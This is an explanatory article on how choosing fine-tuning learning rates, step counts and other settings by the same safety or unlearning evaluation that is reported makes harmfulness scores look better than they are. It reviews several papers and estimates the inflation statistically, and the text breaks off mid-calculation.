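# Choosing fine-tuning settings with the same safety evaluation that is reported as the result

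## The choice of learning rate and step count, and how it biases a safety result

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished language model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Researchers use it to teach a model a new task, to make it refuse dangerous requests, or to remove something it has learned. They have to choose a learning rate and a step count, which set how fast and for how long the model trains. Because nobody can calculate the right values in advance, they commonly train several versions, test each one and keep the best. If they then publish the winner's score on that same test, the score will on average be too good, because part of the winner's lead was luck on those particular questions that will not repeat on new ones.

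Machine-learning textbooks forbid tuning settings on the test set. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) write in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* that the field considers it a cardinal sin, but they also list several well-known image and language projects that did it anyway. In safety work, the practice tends to make a model look safer than it is, which matters because readers use the published figure for harmful answers to judge how much danger remains.

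### What the two settings do

Safety fine-tuning can mean training a model on examples of refusal so that it turns down harmful requests, or training it on something harmless, such as general instructions, while trying to keep the refusals it already had. Keeping those refusals is difficult. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a recurring observation that training a model for a task makes it somewhat less safe. Unlearning is a related technique with a narrower goal, which *Learning What to Forget* (2026) describes as removing the targeted knowledge while preserving as much of the model's original usefulness as possible.

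Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Each training step uses a small batch of examples and shifts the weights in a direction that makes the model fit those examples better. The learning rate sets the size of the shift. The step count is the number of shifts, which papers often give in epochs, or full passes through the training data. The operating point is the learning rate and step count used to produce the fine-tuned model that researchers report on.

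Learning rate and step count together largely determine how far the weights move from their starting values, and refusals tend to weaken as that distance grows. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, found that models whose weights had moved further from the original also gave more harmful answers. When they added random noise to a model's weights, its safety disappeared at a noise level where its ordinary ability was declining only slowly. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) offers a further reason, which is that the weight changes that improve the task tend to conflict in direction with those that preserve safety.

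In unlearning, a poorly chosen learning rate can leave the unwanted knowledge in place or damage knowledge the model should keep. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), one method left the unwanted knowledge essentially intact after eight epochs at three of the four learning rates tried. In *SALMUBench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in multimodal models, one method reached its forgetting target only at learning rates that also severely damaged the model's general knowledge.

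Kim and colleagues also measured how much the settings affect refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model, on Dolly, a harmless collection of about 15,000 instructions and answers, and then gave it 520 harmful prompts. With default settings, the model answered 83 of them (15.96%) harmfully. After the researchers adjusted the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and a related setting, their "best tuned" model answered 24 (4.62%) harmfully. Its score for ordinary instruction-following rose from 4.46 to 4.89 on a ten-point scale.

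The paper doesn't describe a separate set of prompts for choosing the settings. If the same 520 prompts guided the choice, the figure of 24 probably makes the tuned model look somewhat safer than it is, although luck with the prompts could hardly explain a fall of 59. The results were weaker on other prompt sets. The rate fell only from 57.5% to 48.85% on WildJailbreak, a set of prompts written to get around refusals, and rose slightly on a set that invites toxic text. The same training can affect a model's responses to some kinds of prompts more than others, so these uneven results don't prove that the chosen settings just happened to do well on the 520 prompts.

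Researchers could skip the search for settings and use a low learning rate and few steps. Some evidence supports the low learning rate. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), an early study, raising the rate from 2×10⁻⁵ to 5×10⁻⁵ increased the share of harmful answers from 23.6% to 46.4% in otherwise identical one-epoch training. However, *DataRx* (2026) compared two learning rates across three models and seven tasks and found that the higher rate generally gave better task accuracy.

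There is no dependable rule for choosing the step count. Kim and colleagues saw harmful answers fall from 15.56% to 8.56% with more epochs at a low learning rate, but stay high throughout at a higher one. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, saw harmful answers rise or hold steady. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, generally saw safety worsen over the first epoch or two and then recover. Because these results differ, researchers have good reason to measure safety at several operating points.

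### Thirty candidates and 300 prompts

A researcher who wants a safer model might train once at each of five learning rates and save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at six points in each run. This set of runs and checkpoints is a sweep, and it gives her 30 candidate models to choose from. Real sweeps can easily be larger. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), an unlearning paper, scores each run every 25 steps.

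She gives each candidate the same 300 harmful prompts. A judge, which is a classifier or another language model, labels every response as harmful, refusing or safe. The verdicts form the score matrix, a table of 9,000 entries with one row per candidate and one column per prompt. A candidate's harmfulness rate is the share of harmful verdicts in its row, and lower is safer.

She cannot judge candidates by harmfulness alone because, as Fraser and colleagues point out, a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on any safety benchmark and be useless. So she also sets a utility floor, the minimum ordinary capability a candidate must keep to be eligible. Suppose all 30 candidates meet it. She picks the one with the lowest harmfulness rate and publishes that rate.

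She used her 300 prompts as the selection set, the prompts whose scores decide which candidate she keeps. She also took the published number from them instead of from a separate report set, which would play no part in the choice.

Her sweep at least followed a plan she fixed beforehand. Many researchers instead tune adaptively, using early scores to decide what to try next. In *Learning What to Forget*, for instance, preliminary runs of one method showed weak forgetting at the smallest learning rates, so the search moved to a narrower and higher range. This is a sensible way to save computing time, but when the early scores come from the same prompts as the reported result, luck influences which settings are tried as well as which one is selected.

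### Why the lowest score is too low

Every score in the sweep reflects both a candidate's real tendency to answer harmfully and some luck. Much of the luck is prompt noise, the variation due to which prompts happen to be in the evaluation. For example, one checkpoint may reliably refuse questions about weapons but often help with fraud. If the 300 prompts include unusually few about fraud, that checkpoint will look safer than it is, while one with the opposite weakness will look less safe than it is.

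Chance also affects the answers, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four models on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the wording is). Each answer counted as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and for between 18% and 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the label varied across the 20 combinations. Fraser and colleagues ran the same evaluation repeatedly on a single model and found that the results varied enough to affect how a researcher would interpret them.

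The bias comes from scoring all 30 candidates and keeping the one with the lowest harmfulness rate. If the researcher had chosen candidate 17 before scoring any of them, its measured rate would sometimes be too high and sometimes too low, but right on average.

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes two models with different learning rates or step counts, and both have a true harmfulness rate of 10%. By chance, each scores either 9% or 11% on the safety evaluation, with equal probability and independently of the other, so each score averages 10%. The researcher reports the lower score. It is 11% only if both models score 11%, which happens one time in four, and 9% otherwise. The reported score therefore averages 9.5%, although both true rates are 10%. With 30 such models, at least one will almost certainly score 9%, and the researcher will report that score.

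Candidates differ in safety, and the one with the lowest score is often one of the safer ones. But a candidate is most likely to score lowest when it is both safe and lucky, so the winner's score, on average, makes it look safer than it is. If one candidate is so far ahead that it would win on any set of prompts, luck doesn't affect the choice and the winner's score is close to unbiased. Luck affects the choice most when many candidates are about equally safe.

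Selection inflation is the amount by which the chosen candidate's score on the selection set exceeds its expected score on fresh prompts of the same kind. It depends on the number of candidates, the number of prompts and how alike the candidates are. Prompts that happen to be easy for every candidate don't add to it, because a shift shared by all 30 favours none of them. The inflation arises in the example even though the researcher did nothing dishonest and no evaluation prompt entered the training data. She can remove it from the number she reports by scoring the chosen checkpoint on prompts that had no part in the choice.

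### Three errors that look similar

Critics of a safety result sometimes confuse this problem with others that need different fixes. The most familiar is leakage, in which the evaluation prompts end up in the training data and the model learns the right response to each. Leakage can inflate a score far more. When Fregonara and colleagues trained models directly on their test data, accuracy reached 100% on the image tasks and at least 98.9% on the language tasks. The gain was far smaller when they only used the test data to choose among 30 configurations. The difference makes sense, because choosing one candidate out of 30 transfers less than five bits of information from the prompts to the final model. Since this kind of selection doesn't put the prompts in the training data, searching that data for leaked prompts won't reveal that the score is inflated.

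When a researcher picks the run with the lowest harmfulness score, that score is probably too low, even if she reports every run. This selection inflation is a separate problem from hiding unfavourable runs. A researcher who runs 60 candidates and mentions 30 also misleads readers about how hard she searched. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, a method for preserving safety during fine-tuning, and for one version of their comparison they took the checkpoint with the lowest harmfulness score. They say so next to the results, which lets readers allow for the choice, but the score still partly reflects luck.

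The third fault is an evaluation that measures the wrong thing. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer multiple-choice questions, and some of these models then replied to harmful prompts with a single letter. The judge marked many of those meaningless replies as unsafe. Kim and colleagues' main measure could err in the other direction, because it counted any response as safe if it contained a phrase from a fixed list that included "illegal" and "Hello!". In unlearning, *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) compared a simple test of whether a fact was gone with a test that also covered related facts from which a model might recover it. The gap between the two tests' results grew as training went on.

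If the judge misreads some answers as safe, testing on new prompts of the same kind with the same judge will repeat the error. A sweep can increase the error, because the candidate with the lowest of 30 harm scores may be the one whose answers the judge most often mistakes for safe.

### A safe checkpoint or a safe recipe

The evidence the researcher needs depends on what she wants to claim. She might claim that the particular checkpoint she picked is safe. Or she might claim that her recipe produces safe models, so that anyone who trains with her data, learning rate and step count can expect a similar result. A company about to release a model cares about the first claim, while most papers that propose a training method make the second.

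The two differ because of run noise, the variation caused by a training run's random seed and data order. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on the same data with the same settings, changing only the seed. In their most extreme case, the harmfulness score after four epochs could be 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, though some of that difference came from randomness in the models' answers. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for each of three recipes and found less variation. The rate of unsafe answers differed by at most 0.023, though the rate of refusing harmless requests differed by as much as 0.080. A third seed could widen either gap.

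A lucky training seed doesn't bias a claim about the checkpoint itself. If chance in training produced weights that refuse more reliably, everyone who uses those weights benefits. The only luck that needs to be removed is luck in the evaluation, and testing the checkpoint on new prompts, with newly generated answers, removes it.

If the claim is about the recipe, a lucky seed contributes to the error, because the next person to follow the recipe will draw a different seed. The running example has 30 candidates but only one run at each learning rate, and the six checkpoints from a run share most of that run's random variation. If the winning rate looks better than the next one, the researcher cannot tell whether the rate or the seed made the difference. To support a claim about the recipe, she has to train again at the chosen learning rate and step count with several new seeds, and score those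 models.

She also has to score them on fresh prompts. Models from the same recipe tend to share weaknesses, so if she chose the recipe partly because the original 300 prompts contained few questions about fraud, the same gap will make the retrained models look safer too. And if her recipe includes the search ("try five learning rates and keep the safest checkpoint"), then each repetition requires five more training runs and another choice among 30 checkpoints.

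## How safety fine-tuning and unlearning papers choose their settings

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) write in an appendix to *SafeMERGE* that DirectHarm and HexPhi, two popular collections of harmful prompts, have no validation split (a portion set aside for tuning), so researchers normally tune on the test set. They add that all the earlier methods in their comparison did the same. They quote no passages from those earlier papers, so their remark doesn't establish how common the practice is. However, it also applies to their own main results, and they are in a position to know how they tuned those.

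### What the SafeMERGE team tuned

SafeMERGE is a method for repairing a model's safety after fine-tuning. It fine-tunes one copy of a model on a task, such as school mathematics, and a second copy on examples of refusing harmful requests. It then subtracts the weights of a base model from those of its safety-trained version to get a direction that it takes to represent safety, and compares each layer of the task copy with that direction. If a layer's similarity to the direction falls below a threshold, τ, SafeMERGE treats the layer as unsafe and blends it with the matching layer of the refusal copy. The blended change in the weights is αΔW_f + (1 − α)ΔW_s, where ΔW_f comes from the task copy, ΔW_s from the refusal copy, and α sets the mix.

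A higher τ replaces more layers, which makes the model safer and tends to make it worse at the task. A lower α has a similar effect. Choosing these settings raises the same problem as choosing a learning rate or step count.

The team supports its choices with results on the same prompts it uses for its headline results. To pick the refusal copy, it trained versions on 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 examples and kept the one with the lowest harmfulness rate. It published rates for DirectHarm and HexPhi, and which version has the lowest rate can depend on which prompt set is used. With Qwen-2-7B, the 500-example version scored 6.8% on DirectHarm and 3.3% on HexPhi, while the 1,000-example version scored 7.5% and 3.0%. Any luck in this choice can carry over to the final model, which takes some of its layers from the refusal copy. For τ and α, the team plotted harmfulness on DirectHarm against task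 accuracy and picked what it calls the optimal trade-off, without giving a formula for weighing the two.

Merging cut the harmfulness rate on DirectHarm from 28.3% to 8.8% for Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics. Luck with the prompts is very unlikely to explain such a large drop. The nearest competing method scored 11.9%, and a favourable choice of settings could more easily affect that three-point lead. However, Djuhera and colleagues also tuned the competing methods, for example by keeping the safest of four versions of one of them.

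### A check with 20% of the prompts

Djuhera and colleagues also tested whether tuning on all the prompts had caused overfitting. They repeated the search on 20% of the data and scored the result on the other 80%. The new search gave a τ of about 0.7, which they describe as identical to the default from the full data. They report that the held-out scores were "statistically consistent" with their main results, and conclude that searching on the full set doesn't cause overfitting.

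This is a sensible test. If a small sample of prompts leads to the same setting as the whole collection, the choice probably depended little on luck with particular prompts, so selection should inflate the reported result only slightly.

However, the team ran the check on only one of the eight model-task combinations in its main comparison. It didn't report the held-out scores or the statistical test, so a reader can't tell whether the harmfulness rate stayed at 8.8% or rose to 10% or 11%. A rise of that size could still count as statistically consistent, depending on the number of prompts.

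The thresholds don't quite match either. Elsewhere, the team gives 0.75 as the best value for this model and lists it again for later experiments. Its published optima of 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75 suggest that it searched in steps of 0.05, so the smaller sample may have led it to a neighbouring setting. The team also mentions only τ when describing the new search. If it kept the refusal copy and the α it had chosen with all the prompts, the held-out 80% had already influenced the model.

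The team later reused its thresholds on three telecommunications tasks, and harmfulness stayed low, with Llama-3.1-8B scoring between 8.2% and 8.7% on DirectHarm. This is decent evidence that the settings carry over to new fine-tuning tasks. But the team measured safety with DirectHarm and HexPhi again, so it did not test whether the settings carry over to new harmful prompts.

When a benchmark has no official validation split, researchers can make their own instead of tuning on the test set. Djuhera and colleagues did this for the check, and they could have done it for every result. They recommend that future safety benchmarks include a validation split.

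### The argument for tuning on the data to be forgotten

Some unlearning researchers defend the practice. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) introduces shared software for testing unlearning methods and uses it to compare eight of them on the TOFU benchmark. Researchers using TOFU fine-tune a model on questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then try to make it forget some of them. Here, a small Llama model had to forget 10% of the material, a forget set of 400 question-and-answer pairs. The remaining material is the retain set.

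Researchers usually avoid tuning on test data because they want to know how a model will do on data it hasn't seen. Dorna and colleagues argue that a developer doing unlearning has a different aim and knows exactly which data the model should forget. The forget set is the whole target, whereas an ordinary test set is a sample of something larger. A developer who must erase the 400 answers in a forget set can therefore keep checking whether the model still knows them and adjusting the settings until it doesn't.

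Dorna and colleagues tune only on metrics that a developer could realistically compute. This rules out metrics that compare the model with a "retain model", which is trained on everything except the forget set, because a developer who had one could release it and skip the unlearning. It also rules out metrics that need fresh data of exactly the same kind as the forget set. That leaves measures of forgetting on the forget set and measures of general usefulness. They tune on the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays low unless both numbers are high.

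The argument holds for a narrow claim. If a company must delete 400 known records and reports how thoroughly it deleted them, the score doesn't have to generalize to any other records.

This argument works less well for other claims that people make from the same benchmark. Each question asks for a fact in only one way, and a user may word it differently. Dorna and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple rewording raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models tenfold, and they include a paraphrase test among their four measures of forgetting. Their argument also doesn't cover usefulness. Nobody can list everything a model should still know, so a usefulness test covers only a sample of it, and tuning on that sample biases the result in the usual way.

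Researchers use benchmarks to rank unlearning methods so that other people can apply the best ones to other data. A claim that one method forgets better than another is therefore about the methods in general, and for that claim the 400 pairs are only a sample.

At the end of their appendix, Dorna and colleagues write that it "remains unanswered" whether the metrics for choosing a model must be separate from those for ranking it. They add that their own benchmark has this limitation, though to a smaller degree than the earlier work they criticise.

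### How the choice of metric changed the ranking

Dorna and colleagues say they gave each method 27 tuning trials, but the settings they list come to 27 combinations for five of the methods, 24 for SimNPO, and 20 each for GradDiff and IdkNLL. For most methods, they tried learning rates of 1×10⁻⁵, 2×10⁻⁵ and 5×10⁻⁵, together with two or three settings specific to each method. For GradDiff and IdkNLL, they tried five learning rates in that range and four weights for the retain set. UNDIAL's learning rates went up to 3×10⁻⁴.

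For each method, they kept the candidate with the best tuning score. They then ranked these winners twice, first by the tuning score and then by a score that also included privacy. To measure privacy, they simulated attackers who try to work out whether the forget set was in the model's training data. A model gets a high privacy score if these attacks give the same results on it as on the retain model.

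| Method | Combinations listed | Forgetting | Usefulness | Tuning score | Privacy | Score with privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 20 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| AltPO | 27 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| IdkDPO | 27 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 27 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| RMU | 27 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| SimNPO | 24 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
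| UNDIAL | 27 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| IdkNLL | 20 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Retain model | none | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.58 |

One figure in this table differs from the published one. Dorna and colleagues print 0.58 for the retain model in both rankings, but that value fits only the score with privacy. Without privacy, the score is the harmonic mean of 0.31 and 0.99, which is about 0.47.

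GradDiff has the highest tuning score, 0.87, far above the retain model's. This is suspicious because the retain model, which never saw the forgotten authors, is the ideal that unlearning tries to imitate. The retain model scores only 0.31 for forgetting, probably because a model can match part of an answer without knowing the fact in it. GradDiff scores 0.97 for forgetting, so it has gone well past what never having learned the data would produce. The simulated attackers could easily tell it apart from the retain model, which is why its privacy score is close to zero. When the score includes privacy, GradDiff drops to last place and SimNPO rises from sixth to first.

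This reversal comes from a fault in the tuning score, which rewards forgetting without limit, so a search tends to find candidates that forget too much. Selection inflation can't explain it, because GradDiff would probably still beat the retain model on new questions about the same authors, scored the same way. Dorna and colleagues similarly write that developers need a way to stop unlearning once the model has returned to its default behaviour.

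The tuning may also have contributed to GradDiff's last place. The tuning score used two of the three parts of the final score but left out privacy. Another of GradDiff's 20 candidates might have forgotten less and kept more privacy, but that candidate would have lost on the tuning score and never reached the final ranking.

Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, found a similar problem with a different measure. They asked GPT-4o to compare each model's answers about authors it was meant to forget with the true answer, some false answers, and the answer of an ideal model that had never seen those authors. On OLMo-2-7B, RMU did best at avoiding the true answer, with a score of 0.92. But it scored only 0.08 for resembling the ideal model, because it often refused to answer. A developer who tuned only on avoiding the true answer would not notice how little the model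 resembled the ideal one. Rezaei and colleagues note that such refusals could reveal that someone had asked for the data to be removed.

### Forgetting an exact string and forgetting a concept

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* accepts part of the argument for testing on the forget set. It says this test may be adequate when the target is one exact string, such as a credit card number or a password, but objects to it when the target is a concept. Photographs of Tokyo Tower, for example, differ in viewpoint, background and style, and a model that has truly forgotten the tower should fail to recognise it in photographs that weren't used in the unlearning.

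The researchers built a benchmark called GEMMU, which covers 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits that the models had learned about in their original training. For each concept, whether the model should forget it or keep it, they used five images for unlearning and kept ten for testing. They also reworded the questions.

In the team's examples, the models looked better on the images used in unlearning than on the held-out images, getting fewer questions right about the forgotten concepts and more right about the retained ones. The gap was much larger for questions with images than for text-only questions, even with the same data and settings. The team shows these gaps as curves without giving an average, so their typical size is unclear.

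The gaps don't measure selection inflation either, because they probably come mostly from overfitting to the forget set. Many unlearning experiments use the same forget set to train the model, choose its settings and report the result. A model trained to fail on five particular images will do unusually badly on those five, even if the researcher tries only one learning rate. This overfitting is closer to leakage than to a lucky choice among candidate settings.

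GEMMU also reviewed eight earlier benchmarks for models that handle images and text. By its count, five reported results on the same examples they used for unlearning, and the other three only partly separated the examples. Five used the same settings for every method, two chose settings separately for each method, and one didn't list its procedure. Where a paper didn't report how it chose settings, GEMMU relied on the released code. The count isn't completely reliable, because GEMMU includes PEBench among the two with separate settings but elsewhere cites it as an example of shared settings.

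Using the same settings for every method removes the search that can produce a lucky winner, but the choice of those settings can still decide which method wins. The team shows this with two methods. KL Min trains the model away from the forgotten answers, with a penalty for changing its other answers. RMU disrupts the model's internal representation of the forgotten material. The team scored both on held-out examples by subtracting performance on forgotten concepts from performance on retained ones. At a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁵, RMU won clearly and KL Min seemed to do nothing. At 5×10⁻⁵, KL Min won by a wide margin. A researcher who sets the shared learning rate after seeing the results is therefore still making a selection.

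For its own ranking of nine methods, the team tuned each method separately. It scored every checkpoint on the unlearning examples, again by performance on retained concepts minus performance on forgotten ones, and kept the best settings and epoch. It then ranked the methods by the same kind of difference on the held-out examples. Because these examples were not used for tuning, choosing the best settings does not inflate the reported scores, even though the tuning and reported metrics are the same.

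The drawback is that the team may have chosen worse candidates, because a checkpoint that has overfitted to the five unlearning images will score well on them and the search may favour it. The team had too few images to set some aside for validation, but recommends doing so in larger benchmarks.

The range of settings the team tried also limits what the ranking can show. Eight of the nine methods use a learning rate, and the team tuned each on two models. Of the 16 learning rates it chose, 12 were the lowest or the highest it had tried. For KL Min on Qwen3-VL-8B, the search picked the highest rate available, 2×10⁻⁵, and the model still correctly answered 88.81% of multiple-choice image questions about the concepts it was supposed to forget, compared with 88.82% before unlearning. KL Min finished seventh of nine on that model and might have done better with a higher rate. Held-out examples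 give an unbiased score for the chosen settings, but they can't show how a method would have done at settings nobody tried.

### Tuning on one metric and reporting another

*Learning What to Forget* tuned on one metric and based its main results on another. It chose the learning rates and loss weights with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to predict which settings are worth trying next. For TOFU, an automatic score that takes little compute guided the search. This score is the extraction strength for retained answers minus the extraction strength for forgotten ones. Extraction strength measures how much of an answer the model must see before it can complete the rest word for word.

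The main results used reworded questions, and another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged the answers. The metric was how much unlearning reduced the judge's score on forgotten material, in the worst case across the rewordings, minus the loss on retained material.

The two metrics sometimes gave very different results. In a test on a small Llama model, the team's own method, ATWU, scored 0.717 on the metric used for tuning, and another method, FUNDIAL, scored 0.712. On the judge's metric, ATWU scored 78.1 and FUNDIAL scored 35.4. If the team had reported only the tuning metric, the two methods would have looked about equally good.

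On a larger Llama model, a method called JensUn reduced the judge's score on forgotten material by 98%, more than any other method. But the resulting model's general answers beat the original model's only 11% of the time, where 50% would mean the two were equally good. The low-compute score doesn't measure the quality of general answers, so a search guided by it could easily miss such damage.

Using a second metric doesn't necessarily remove selection inflation. If both metrics test the same facts, and a particular candidate happens to forget those facts easily, it will look good on both metrics even if the questions are reworded. The bias is probably smaller than if the team had tuned on the judge's metric directly, because the two metrics agree only loosely. The team also ran each final evaluation once, to save on computing and judging costs, so its results don't show how much they would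 change with a new training seed.

The same paper gives a good reason to search settings thoroughly. After the team had tuned every method, RMU came third on TOFU with a larger Llama model, scoring 85.9 to JensUn's 88.3 and ATWU's 91.7. Earlier papers had ranked RMU below several newer methods, and the team thinks those papers hadn't tuned it enough. A researcher who barely tunes in order to avoid selection inflation may therefore underestimate a method.

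Rezaei and colleagues published results for every value of one setting, the choice of old checkpoint. Their method needs a checkpoint from before the model saw the forget set. They fine-tune that checkpoint on the forget set, record how the weights move, and subtract a multiple of that movement from the final model. With OLMo-2-7B, they tried five checkpoints. The three most recent gave similar results, with scores from 0.82 to 0.84 for avoiding the true answer and from 0.42 to 0.45 for resembling the ideal model. The oldest scored 0.78 and 0.31. Reporting all five shows that the choice among recent checkpoints hardly matters. However, it also gives the method five chances to have the best number in a column, while each competing method has one.

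Researchers can also influence a result by excluding candidates, even when they aren't choosing the best one. In a separate study, Dorna and colleagues tested how well unlearning metrics hold up when someone later alters the model. They started with about 400 unlearned models and excluded those that hadn't forgotten enough according to the metric under study. They also set a utility floor, excluding models that had lost more than 20% of their usefulness. When they removed this floor, the metrics held up less well to quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. The floor is reasonable, because nobody would want to use a badly damaged model, and the researchers disclose its effect.

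GradDiff's results vary widely across these papers. It ranked first on Dorna and colleagues' tuning score but last once they counted privacy. Rezaei and colleagues gave it only 0.45 for avoiding the true answer. On GEMMU, where it is called GADiff, it ranked first on one model and second on the other. The papers used different models and metrics as well as different settings, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from tuning.

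### How to recognise tuning on the reported prompts

Researchers may tune on the test set without saying so. The most basic sign is that the paper describes a search for settings but never identifies the prompts used to choose them. If the paper also uses only one collection of harmful prompts, that collection was probably used both to choose the settings and to produce the reported results. Kim and colleagues' comparison of default and tuned settings fits this description.

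Phrases such as "best checkpoint" or "optimal threshold" are another sign if the paper gives no criterion for them. The reader needs to know what measure the choice was based on and which data it was measured on. SafeMERGE refers to an "optimal trade-off" but doesn't say how much task accuracy is worth giving up for a lower harmfulness rate. If researchers decide this after seeing the results, they have more freedom to choose a flattering candidate than the number of settings suggests.

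Settings that differ between methods or models without explanation also deserve attention. A single round value for every model looks like a default, but values such as 0.7, 0.75 and 0.65 for three different models suggest that someone looked at each model's results before choosing. This is harmless if the paper explains which data guided the search, as the GEMMU paper does by listing the values tried for each method and marking the ones chosen.

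Repeated numbers can provide firmer evidence that a paper used the same prompts to choose its settings and to report its results. Papers often justify design choices with ablations, side experiments that change one part of the method at a time. If an ablation reports the same number as the main results, both almost certainly used the same prompts. The SafeMERGE paper reports a harmfulness rate of 8.8% for Llama-3.1-8B in its main results, in an ablation on how to measure similarity between layers, and in another on how to merge them.

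None of these signs is proof. Researchers who mention no split may have copied their settings from an earlier paper without searching. The reader should still check how the earlier researchers chose those settings, because the values may carry some bias if they were tuned on the same benchmark. This information is often outside the main text. Djuhera and colleagues and Dorna and colleagues both explain their tuning in appendices, and for some benchmarks the GEMMU team had to look in the released code.

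## Calculating how much a sweep inflates the reported score

If fine-tuning settings were chosen using the same prompts as the reported score, a reader can estimate how far off that score is likely to be. A first estimate needs only the number of candidate settings, the number of prompts and a rough harmfulness rate. It assumes that all the candidates are equally safe and that their scores vary independently, so it overestimates the inflation in most real sweeps. Correcting for shared prompts and real differences in safety lowers the estimate.

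### The inflation for equally safe candidates

Suppose every candidate has the same true harmfulness rate, p, and the researcher scores each one on n prompts. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in one score, is √(p(1 − p)/n). In the running example, a true rate of 10% and 300 prompts give √(0.1 × 0.9/300), or 1.73 percentage points. With this many prompts, the scores roughly follow a normal distribution.

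The researcher keeps the lowest of k scores, so she needs to know how far below average the lowest of k random draws usually falls. Because the bell curve is symmetric, this equals the expected distance of the highest draw above average. For a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that distance is

m_k = ∫ x · k · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(k−1) dx.

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. Any of the k draws could be the highest, which gives the factor k, and the other k − 1 draws must all fall below it, which gives the power. A computer can evaluate the integral, and for 30 draws the answer is 2.04. Multiplying by the standard error converts it to percentage points:

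selection inflation ≈ m_k × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For 30 candidates and 300 prompts, the expected inflation is 2.04 × 1.73, or 3.5 points. The winner will show about 6.5% on average, although its true rate is 10%. A conventional 95% confidence interval around 6.5% runs from about 3.7% to 9.3%, so it excludes the true rate. The formula for that interval assumes nobody chose the model by its score.

The next table gives the expected inflation in percentage points for other sweeps, again with a true rate of 10%. The first row lists m_k.

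| Prompts | Standard error | 5 candidates | 10 candidates | 30 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (m_k) | | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.04 | 2.51 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 7.5 |
| 300 | 1.73 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

Inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates. With 300 prompts, going from 30 candidates to 100 adds less than a point. To halve the inflation in the running example, the researcher would need four times as many prompts or a sweep of four candidates instead of 30. Only candidates that meet the utility floor count towards k, because the others cannot be selected.

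The bell curve slightly exaggerates the inflation, because a low harmfulness rate has less room to fall than to rise. If we instead use the binomial distribution, which describes counts of harmful answers exactly, the winner in the running example scores 6.6% rather than 6.5%. The error is largest in the top right corner of the table, where the exact figure is 6.7 points rather than 7.5.

The inflation also depends on the true rate. If the true rate is 5%, the same sweep lowers the reported rate by 2.6 points, a smaller absolute change but one that cuts the rate roughly in half.

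### Correcting for shared prompts

The calculation so far assumes that the 30 scores are independent, but all the candidates answer the same 300 prompts. Let ρ be the correlation between two candidates' scores, which is 0 if they vary independently and 1 if they always move together. Random error shared by all the candidates gives none of them an advantage, so only the individual part of the error contributes to the inflation. The standard error of that part is √(1 − ρ) times the original, so the inflation is multiplied by the same factor. At ρ = 0.8, the inflation in the running example falls from 3.5 points to about 1.6.

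The researcher can estimate ρ from her score matrix by counting how often two candidates receive different verdicts on the same prompt. If two candidates each have a true rate of 10% and their correlation is 0.8, they disagree on 3.6% of prompts, or about 11 out of 300. If d is the disagreement rate, the inflation is approximately m_k × √(d/(2n)), which again gives 1.6 points. Some pairs will disagree more than others, since two checkpoints from the same run are usually more alike than two from different learning rates. Using the largest disagreement rate of any pair gives a cautious estimate of the inflation.

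The value of 0.8 is only an illustration, but high correlations are common when people build similar models for the same task. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) studied submissions to a Kaggle machine-learning competition on photo quality. They repeatedly split the hidden test labels in two and compared the top 50 submissions on the two halves. The scores tended to shift in the same direction from one half to the other, which they attribute to related models failing on roughly the same photos.

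Random variation in the wording of answers lowers the correlation. Two copies of the same checkpoint will receive different verdicts on some prompts, and a search can select the copy that scored higher by luck. The researcher can reduce this noise by generating several answers to each prompt and averaging the verdicts, but this doesn't reduce prompt noise because the extra answers are all to the same prompts.

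### Correcting for real differences in safety

Real candidates also differ in how safe they are. Suppose the 30 true rates follow a bell curve around 10%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The measured scores then vary because of both these differences and sampling noise, with a combined standard deviation of √(2² + 1.73²), or 2.65 points. The lowest score will be about 2.04 × 2.65 = 5.4 points below the average, at 4.6%.

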